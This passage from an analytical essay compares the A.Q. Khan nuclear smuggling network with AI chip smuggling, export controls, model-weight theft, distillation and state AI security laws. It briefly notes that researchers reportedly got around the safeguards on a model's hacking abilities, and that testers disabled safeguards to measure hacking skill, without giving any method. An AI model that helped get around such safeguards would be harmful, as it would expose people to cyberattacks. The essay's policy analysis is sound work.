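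Writers also disagree about whether Khan helped his customers at all. Corera (2006) argues in *Shopping for Bombs* that he "lowered the barriers of entry for the nuclear game". Montgomery argues that the spread of Khan's centrifuges slowed his customers' programmes and was, on balance, a success for non-proliferation.

Montgomery's argument starts with the designs Khan stole, which were incomplete and inaccurate plans for a complicated centrifuge that its European developers had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler centrifuge to pursue it. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's eventual design took six years, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple machines themselves. Libya and Iran inherited the difficult design without the practical experience needed to make it work. The shared parts also helped intelligence services recognise orders,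 and knowledge of the machines later helped in the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant. North Korea did build Khan's better model, but it used plutonium in its first nuclear test, in 2006.

The comparison with the two-year average is the weakest part of this argument. The countries behind that average could develop a centrifuge themselves, whereas Montgomery himself stresses that Libya and Iran lacked the necessary industry and trained people. On their own, they might have taken far longer than two years, or given up. Iran has also made good use of what it bought. By 2023 it had developed at least ten centrifuge models and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium, according to RUSI, although it relied heavily on its own illicit purchasing to do so.

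Montgomery's argument is stronger for Libya, which spent heavily and never ran a plant. But even that failure depended on informants inside the network and the seizure of a ship. Libya had ordered machines to make its own spare parts, and if the remaining deliveries had arrived, its engineers would have had years to learn how to use them.

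## AI chips, resellers and the states they pass through

The engineers and firms that equipped Libya mostly worked in countries that had joined the NPT, so their sales went against commitments their own governments had made. No such treaty covers AI chips. The United States restricts their export to China under its own law, so a reseller in Southeast Asia who sends American chips on to Shanghai may commit a serious crime under US law but no crime under the laws of the country where he works.

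### A national law that follows the goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the export rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules cover the first sale from the United States and re-exports, which are later shipments between foreign countries. A Malaysian company that has never done business in America may therefore need a US licence to ship a server it already owns to another country.

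This claim can be hard to enforce. A state usually extradites a suspect only for conduct that is also a crime under its own law, and many states apply a similar test before they send evidence. If the re-export broke no local law, American prosecutors may have to wait for the suspect to travel. Their position is stronger when part of the scheme took place in the United States, as it did in all the cases below.

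A national rule has some advantages over a treaty. A government that wants an offender punished can prosecute the case itself, whereas in 2004 the United States had to hope that Switzerland, Germany and South Africa would act on its intelligence. A government can also change its own rules quickly. BIS put its latest chip rule into force three days after filing it, while the Zangger Committee took until 1994 to add a long section on enrichment to its trigger list.

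One government can also loosen such a rule by itself. In December 2025 the United States announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. On the same day, The Wire China reports, the Justice Department revealed that it had broken up a smuggling ring, and many of the ring's chips were H200s. The smugglers had still broken the law, because they had no licence. But it is hard for the United States to ask Malaysia or Singapore to treat a shipment as a grave danger when it may approve the next one.

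### The rules in December 2026

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including those under an American arms embargo, such as China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the transaction.

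The rule also covers rented computing. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model on them over the internet without any chip entering China. BIS now requires a licence for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under the arms embargo. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that this will hurt Chinese firms that train models in countries like Malaysia and Thailand.

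Much depends on how officials interpret the word "significant" and whether an exporter can find out who a data centre's customers are. The exporter can check the address before shipping, but the customers may change every month.

The exemption for American buyers also needs watching. A CBS News investigation, summarised in ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A sale inside the United States is not an export, so such a company can buy chips without a licence and needs one only when they leave the country. By then the manufacturer may no longer know where they are.

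### Operation Gatekeeper

The smuggling ring the Justice Department exposed in December 2025 bought and repackaged chips inside the United States. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

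Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company. They allege that straw buyers told suppliers the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company, "Sandkyan". The shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly agreed to tell the people inspecting the chips for a Hong Kong logistics company not to mention China. He also allegedly helped devise a story to persuade the authorities to release detained goods.

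German customs officers had stopped Ernst Piffl's centrifuge parts, which were described as ballpoint-pen casings, and this method of disguising shipments has hardly changed. As in Piffl's case, the warehouses, companies and suspects were all in the prosecutors' own country, so they did not need Hong Kong to answer a request for evidence.

### The servers at the warehouse

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed a much larger case. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* does not name the American server manufacturer, but *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) identifies it as Super Micro Computer. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

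According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. The Libyan order had likewise been routed through Dubai. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers was diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, though they do not say that the whole $2.5 billion worth went to China.

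The manufacturer's own compliance staff wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be keeping the real ones. Some were on display at an audit in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas again, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them. Surveillance cameras recorded the brokers doing this.

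Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The allegations suggest that scheduled inspections are unreliable, since a buyer who knows the date can arrange what the inspector will find.

### The order that two companies questioned

In another case announced that month, the chips never left the seller. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, claiming to act for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers from a Californian supplier for about $170 million, 600 of which contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going there and paid more than $20 million in advance, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

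When the supplier began a compliance review, English asked it to copy in his partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly. The supplier noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that none of the email's recipients were from the Thai company. The chip's manufacturer then tried to verify the Thai customer and could not. The sale fell through, as did an order for 500 more servers that English placed in April 2024 in the name of a second Thai company.

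Prosecutors could still charge all three with conspiracy, which, like South Africa's possession offence, applies even if no goods leave the country.

The evidence of what Kelly and Zheng knew is unusually direct. Kelly drafted a message to possible partners that described China as a banned country and the business as worth millions of dollars in profit per order. In a text message that prosecutors have since quoted, Zheng told him to remove every mention of China and added that nobody could use what they only talked about as evidence against them. Gotthard Lerch's prosecutors, by contrast, needed witnesses from three continents to establish what he knew.

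A fourth case followed in October 2026, when the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) identifies them as Malaysia and Singapore.

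| Defendants | Goods, as prosecutors describe them | Charges | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, Gong, Yuan | At least $160 million of chips, exported or attempted | Smuggling and export offences, or conspiracy to commit them | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, Gong and Yuan not guilty |
| Liaw, Chang, Sun | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted | Conspiracy to break export law, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, Chang was a fugitive when charged |
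| Zheng, Kelly, English | $170 million order, not completed | Conspiracy to smuggle and to break export law | Charged in March 2026 |
| Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Three counts, including conspiracy to break export law | Arrested in October 2026 |

The maximum penalties are heavy by the standards of the Khan cases. Conspiracy to violate the export act carries up to 20 years in prison, while Albrecht Migule could have received at most three years in West Germany. Hsu faces up to ten years, and his company faces a maximum penalty of twice its gross gain from the offence. That penalty cancels the expected profit only if the authorities catch at least half of all offenders, and nobody knows whether they do.

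### How many chips reach China

The price of English's order can be used to convert the prosecutors' dollar figures roughly into numbers of chips. The order was $170 million for 750 servers, or about $227,000 each. Servers of this kind usually hold eight AI chips, so each chip comes to about $28,000, including a share of the rest of the server. At that price, the $510 million in the Super Micro case would buy about 18,000 chips, Lui's $300 million about 10,600 and the $160 million in Operation Gatekeeper about 5,600, for a total of about 34,000. If everything the Southeast Asian company bought went to China, the total would be about 104,000.

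The conversion could easily be off by a third. Newer servers cost more than English's, which would lower the count, but loose chips cost less than chips in a finished server, which would raise it. Some of the Gatekeeper chips also never left the United States.

Court cases also cover only the smuggling that investigators found. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on reported deals and other indirect evidence because nobody can count smuggled chips directly.

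The median estimate for a single year is about four times the 34,000 chips that the prosecutors' minimum figures imply for all the cases together. Either the estimate is too high, or most smuggling had not led to a public prosecution. The second is more likely, given that a single customer allegedly moved half a billion dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks. But the ratio is only weak evidence, because the two sets of figures cover different periods.

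### What Malaysia and Singapore can punish

Local law has begun to fill part of the gap. On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting US-origin AI chips, or sending them through the country, would need a permit under the Strategic Trade Act, which parliament had passed after the SCOPE affair. The chips were not on the act's control list at the time, so the ministry relied on the catch-all control, which requires 30 days' notice.

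That allowed quick action but may not reliably support a conviction. A defence lawyer could argue that a Chinese company training a chatbot has no programme for weapons of mass destruction, and a prosecutor would then have to prove a link to such weapons, which the American rule does not require. Putting the chips on the control list would solve this problem, because a listed item needs a permit whatever its use.

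The police investigation and the two customs seizures of servers in Malaysia had led to no known charges by mid-November 2026. Malaysia now has a relevant law and has found some shipments, so it has improved on 2004 in the first two of the six enforcement steps, but it is still unclear whether it can punish anyone.

In February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would ultimately use the servers. Ministers said that the servers, from American manufacturers, had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore does not regard itself as bound to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but its prosecutors could bring the case because deceiving a supplier is a crime under Singapore's own law, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

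A similar charge against Tahir in 2004 would not have required Malaysian prosecutors to show that centrifuge parts were controlled.

Fraud law can substitute for export law only if someone lied to a supplier, and suppliers ask about the end user largely because American rules require it. A trader who buys chips second-hand from a seller who asks no questions has deceived nobody. A fraud charge also becomes more complicated if some of the supplier's own managers knew the truth, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

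Both governments have to deal with an American rule they did not write. Singapore is reviewing the new licence requirements, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

### Inspectors, sellers and Jensen Huang's testimony

Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025 that BIS had a single export control officer to check on buyers across Southeast Asia and Australasia. One officer cannot visit every data centre in Malaysia, let alone return unannounced. The officer also depends on the host government's consent. An IAEA inspector has a firmer legal basis for access, because the inspected state has signed an agreement that sets out where inspectors may go.

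Most of the checking therefore falls to the companies that sell the chips. The supplier and chip manufacturer in English's case checked carefully. But a company earns money from each sale it approves, and American senators doubt that Nvidia has been careful enough.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators asked about Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, and about Huang's relationship with one of its former executives, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he did not believe she was a spy.

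Nvidia is investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates smuggled chips and has found no proof that they did, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating.

A blocked inspection proves little by itself, since customers may have honest reasons to keep strangers out of a data centre. But Nvidia can refuse further sales to customers who don't allow inspections. Because its chips are scarce, this gives it considerable power over buyers, so it has less excuse for not asking to inspect.

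### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has diverted them. Possible mechanisms include inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip itself.

A signal can show that a chip is not in China without revealing exactly where it is. A computer at a known location, such as Singapore, sends the chip a request and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, and delaying it would only make the chip seem farther away. To fool the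 check, he would have to copy the secret key with which the chip identifies itself, or keep a genuine chip near Singapore to answer for each one he had moved.

The replicas in the Super Micro case would have failed this test because a server that doesn't work can't respond. But a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Beijing were renting it over the internet.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond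 when journalists asked it to confirm his account. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because a method can be feasible on new chips and still be expensive or unreliable across hundreds of thousands of them.

Supporters of the bill also criticize it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors can come at short notice, so nobody has time to move what they are looking for. The warehouse full of replicas supports this point. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, because the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the first requirement. The department would also choose which of the mechanisms to use.

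The bill was not yet law in November 2026, and accounts of its progress differ. Rehman writes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March and that Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December. Newsroom America describes an earlier stage, with the bill one of three on chip security being considered for the Senate's version of the defence bill.

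### Chips and centrifuge parts

In some ways AI chips are much easier to control than the goods Khan wanted. His network could have centrifuge parts made in ordinary workshops, but very few companies can design a leading AI chip, and fewer can manufacture one. A smuggler therefore has to get chips from somebody who bought them from a known source. Each chip is also a recognisable product with a serial number. A customs officer who opens a box of AI servers can look up the model, whereas even specialists struggled to identify SCOPE's parts.

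The quantities involved also make chip purchases easier to detect. The centrifuge parts on the BBC China fitted into five containers, whereas a company training a large model needs thousands of chips, a building and a great deal of electricity. Banks and suppliers can notice an order of that size because it involves payments of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

The lawful trade in AI chips is enormous, while almost nobody had a lawful reason to buy a centrifuge rotor. Thousands of servers on their way to a data centre in Johor are not suspicious in themselves. To tell whether the shipment is legal, an officer would have to know whether the data centre exists, whether the servers will stay there and who will use them. In this respect AI chips are more like Asher Karni's spark gaps, which any hospital might order, than Piffl's centrifuge scoops.

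A partial delivery of chips is also far more useful to the buyer than a partial delivery of centrifuge parts. Libya could not enrich uranium with the equipment it received because the rotors were missing. A Chinese company that receives half the servers it ordered can still use that half. Intercepting half the shipments of centrifuge parts might therefore stop a programme, but intercepting half the chip shipments would only halve the supply.

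A Chinese developer can get much of the benefit of an AI chip by renting it remotely, and the company renting it out may be breaking no law in its own country. The nuclear trade has no counterpart to this, since Libya could not have enriched uranium by renting centrifuges in Dubai.

An AI chip loses much of its value within a few years as better ones appear, whereas a centrifuge smuggled in 2002 would still enrich uranium today. This helps enforcers to some extent, because delaying a delivery by two years harms a buyer of chips more than a buyer of centrifuges. But if a prosecution takes four years, as Lerch's did, the chips will hardly matter by the time it ends.

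### The dispute over tighter control

In the opening statements in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, told Huang that the door to China must be slammed shut and the key thrown away. Scott complained of smuggling through intermediaries and of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify his sales to China. Both senators agree that China's military should not benefit from American chips and that the present controls let it do so.

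The prosecutions support the claim that chips get past the export controls. They are less useful for judging how much damage this does, because the public charges describe what the defendants shipped but contain little about what the buyers did with it.

Companies and governments in the transit countries see the costs. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that the November rule could make data centres in Thailand more expensive to build, while the conditional exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over other operators there. The rule favours American buyers regardless of their compliance record. Malaysia long made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Washington has a practical reason to take the complaint seriously because it needs these countries' customs officers. BIS has room to revise the rule, which *Commerce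 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes is interim.

Other critics think the controls defeat their purpose. In May 2025 Huang called them a failure, arguing that they had cost Nvidia much of its Chinese market and encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He had an obvious commercial interest in this view, but R. Scott Kemp makes a similar argument about centrifuges, that a capable state denied the technology will eventually build it. That argument would apply more strongly to China than to Libya, which was far less capable.

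The smugglers' profits are evidence against the strong form of this argument. If Chinese chips were already good and plentiful enough, no buyer would pay a large premium for American ones with no warranty and a risk of seizure. Controls that raise the price and delay delivery do hinder buyers, at least for now. They also widen the smugglers' margin, as they did in Khan's time, so tighter rules will need more people to enforce them.

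## Model weights as goods that can be copied

A company that trains an AI model on thousands of chips ends up with a file of model weights, the numbers the model learned. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which a gigabit connection can send abroad in about six hours. Customs officers don't see the transfer, and the owner still has the original file.

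Export law can cover files as well as physical goods. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act applies to a technical document read out over the telephone, and American law defines technology as information "in tangible or intangible form", according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The American control list included an entry for model weights for 22 months, but nobody enforced it, and as of December 2026 no entry names them.

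### The rule of January 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. Besides capping chip exports, the rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights secret and lets customers use it only over the internet. The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

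The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the rule did not restrict the publication of open weights, which anyone can download. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Closed models would therefore have become exempt whenever someone published the weights of a more powerful one.

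The rule also applied to weights produced abroad on controlled American chips (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). Companies from allied countries could move weights abroad without a licence if they stored them in secure facilities. Operators had to use dedicated machines, vet their staff and limit how much data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole model within six months, operators could offer access only through a narrow interface checked against theft. For a file of Kimi K3's size, the six-month limit works out at about 180 kilobytes a second. One person reading a chatbot's answers needs far less, but a service with thousands of simultaneous users could easily need more.

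These security conditions were the part of the rule most likely to hinder theft, since a thief would not apply for a licence. But they covered only weights stored outside the United States, so they would have done little to protect weights on a server in California.

### Withdrawal and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

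GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the department's announcement had only adopted a policy of non-enforcement and that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, though a company could argue in its defense that it had relied on the department's press release. The rule was not formally repealed until 19 November 2026, as part of the new chip rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", and Morrison Foerster confirms that the repeal removed the list entry for model weights.

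Export law still covers model weights to some extent. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, giving a foreigner access to weights is probably still a release of technology. But technology that is not on a control list generally needs a licence only for certain destinations, users and uses, or when the government tells a particular company that it needs one.

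### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used that last power against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In a letter, it required the company to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide.

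A second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos, but not those on Fable. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then withdrew the controls on both models. International customers regained access to Fable on 1 July.

The legal basis was doubtful. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it the power to regulate such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The Harvard Law Review calls the department's position a considerable stretch, because a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the weights.

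A letter forbidding Anthropic to send the weights themselves abroad would have had a stronger legal basis. The department can therefore still control a named company's weights within a day, without any list entry. This works when the company obeys the law and knows where its weights are.

### Break-ins, leaks, publication and imitation

An owner can lose control of a model through a break-in or a disloyal employee. The owner may also publish the model, or a competitor may imitate it. The table shows which criminal offences apply.

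| Route | United States | Germany, Switzerland, South Africa, Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Economic Espionage Act | Hacking is a crime in all four |
| Leak by an insider | Economic Espionage Act | Trade-secret offences in Germany and Switzerland, possibly computer-crime law in the other two |
| Publication by the owner | None | None aimed at weights |
| Imitation through outputs | None specific, possibly fraud | None specific, possibly fraud |

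The law covers break-ins well, so cases are likely to fail at detection or extradition. The owner may not notice that someone has copied the weights. If the intruder works from China, which does not extradite its citizens, American prosecutors can do little more than publish an indictment.

Insiders also raise a legal difficulty. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the federal hacking law does not cover a person who misuses files he was entitled to open. In such cases prosecutors have to rely on trade-secret law, which carries up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. They must show that the owner took reasonable steps to keep the secret. In the first case against Gotthard Lerch, Cologne prosecutors relied on a similar law and lost for lack of proof.

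Leaked weights can also become public. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on an internet forum, about a week after Meta began giving them to researchers. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights kept circulating, and no prosecution is publicly known.

An owner who publishes model weights commits no export offence, because American export rules exempt published software and European Union law exempts technology in the public domain. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system that would allow more open release for models shown to be safe. Microsoft (2026) hosts an open letter that instead emphasises the importance of open weights, which people can inspect, modify and run on their own machines. A tiered system in one country would not bind a developer in another.

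### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, an imitator sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service, which is a matter for a civil court. American trade-secret law expressly allows reverse engineering. The Harvard Law Review describes a similar gap in export law, which lets a foreigner in the United States receive a finished program even though he might laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

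Prosecutors could try a fraud charge if the imitator opened accounts under false names, much as Singapore charged men who had allegedly lied to server suppliers. But an imitator who instead buys records of other people's conversations with a model may have deceived nobody, like the trader who buys chips second-hand. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as elusive.

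Congress is considering several proposals. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an article in a student magazine, supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and calls for the government to put the Chinese laboratories involved on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from October that would have a federal agency write guidance and bring companies together. Guidance may help companies defend themselves, but it carries no penalty. Being put on the Entity List is a penalty, though a weaker one for a laboratory that already needs a licence to buy the best American chips. The government had listed no Chinese laboratory for distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is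 Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Companies have changed their products. For example, Anthropic stopped letting users edit conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

How much imitation matters is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) says the practice could undercut the chip controls. Outsiders can hardly measure the effect, because a laboratory that trained on a rival model's answers has no reason to disclose how much they helped. Such a laboratory still needs chips to train the imitation.

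### What California and New York ask of developers

If the police are unlikely to catch a thief, the owner's security matters more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold the Diffusion Rule used. Developers of these models must publish a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by outsiders or their own staff.

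California sets no minimum security standard. Each company chooses its own measures, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its own framework. A careful company can therefore expose itself to more liability than one that promises little. A company must report a theft of weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and it then has 15 days to do so. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the company would not have to report the theft.

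New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by requiring reports of weight thefts that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

### Weights and centrifuge drawings

Khan's trade also included information that people could copy. The Tinners had digital weapon designs on their computers, and when the Swiss government tried to destroy every copy, it missed a set in its own archive. Nobody can recall a file once it has spread, whether it contains weapon designs or model weights.

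Libya had centrifuge drawings but still needed special metal, precise machine tools and people who could make the parts, and authorities could catch its suppliers at any of those stages. Model weights need no such manufacturing. Someone who has the file, ordinary software and enough suitable chips can run the model the same day.

South Africa could prosecute Johan Meyer for possessing enrichment equipment because almost nobody had an innocent reason to own it. A similar ban on possessing published weights would be hard to justify or enforce. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. A ban would make offenders of many ordinary companies, but a government can still prohibit the use of such models in its own offices.

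### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to control something that people could copy. Until the late 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 supporters took a printed copy of a new version's source code to Europe, where volunteers scanned it into computers. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls.

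Woodward and Rogoyski make the usual point that export controls work poorly on software that people can share at almost no cost. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the United States cannot effectively restrict advanced capabilities once weights are public.

The encryption controls did delay the spread of good encryption, but they also did lasting damage to security. For years American companies sold foreign customers deliberately weakened products, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys, which left their visitors open to attack.

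The comparison with encryption fits open weights well but closed weights less well. The mathematics of encryption was published in journals, and a few competent programmers anywhere could use it to write a working program, but nobody can rebuild a leading AI model from a journal article without a huge amount of computing.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the main reply to the sceptics. It argues that trained models are inherently difficult to control because people can share them so easily, whereas governments can detect chips, count them and deny them to particular users.

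The reply is stronger for training a model than for running a stolen one. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, the roughly 34,000 chips in the American smuggling cases would need nearly three months to perform 10^26 calculations. Running Kimi K3 at one byte per weight takes only about 20 of the newer H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, plus some spare memory. Three eight-chip servers would be enough, and would cost about $680,000 at the $227,000 per server in Tommy Shad English's order.

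A criminal group could afford enough chips to run a stolen model. A company serving millions of customers, or a government running many copies at once, would need many thousands. Chip controls therefore limit how widely a thief can use a stolen model, but they will not stop him from using it.

### How far open models trail

Controls on model weights can protect a capability only until someone publishes a model that has it. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* estimated that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. After the release of Kimi K3, Woodward and Rogoyski described the gap in hacking ability as real but narrowing.

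The order to Anthropic shows how little time this leaves. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable returned and planned to publish the weights before the end of July. Palladium, an American magazine, wrote that K3 performed about as well as Fable on benchmarks. British and American government testers found a clearer difference in hacking. In tests on 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20 flaws on average. K3 completed a simulated break-in to a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had those abilities. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

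If open-weight developers keep up that pace, perfect secrecy would delay wide access to a new capability by only a few months. The delay might be longer if China restricted its own companies' releases, which Woodward and Rogoyski consider possible, or if American companies stopped distillation. Someone who stole a model before its release could also gain a longer lead.

A lead of a few months can still be worth protecting. While the June controls were in force, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. They could use it to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model, though this would help only if they also fixed the flaws they found.

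## People who carry technical knowledge, from Khan in Amsterdam to AI engineers

Controls on chips and model weights do not cover what engineers know, and engineers take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Khan began in a lawful job at a Dutch engineering firm. He committed no crime by leaving it or by going to work in Pakistan, but he had no right to take secret documents with him or to ask former colleagues for more. Under similar rules today, AI and chip engineers may take their skills to a new employer but not their old employer's secrets. Export lawyers use the term "intangible transfer" for passing on controlled knowledge by file, speech, teaching or employment, with no goods crossing a border.

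### Khan's job in Amsterdam

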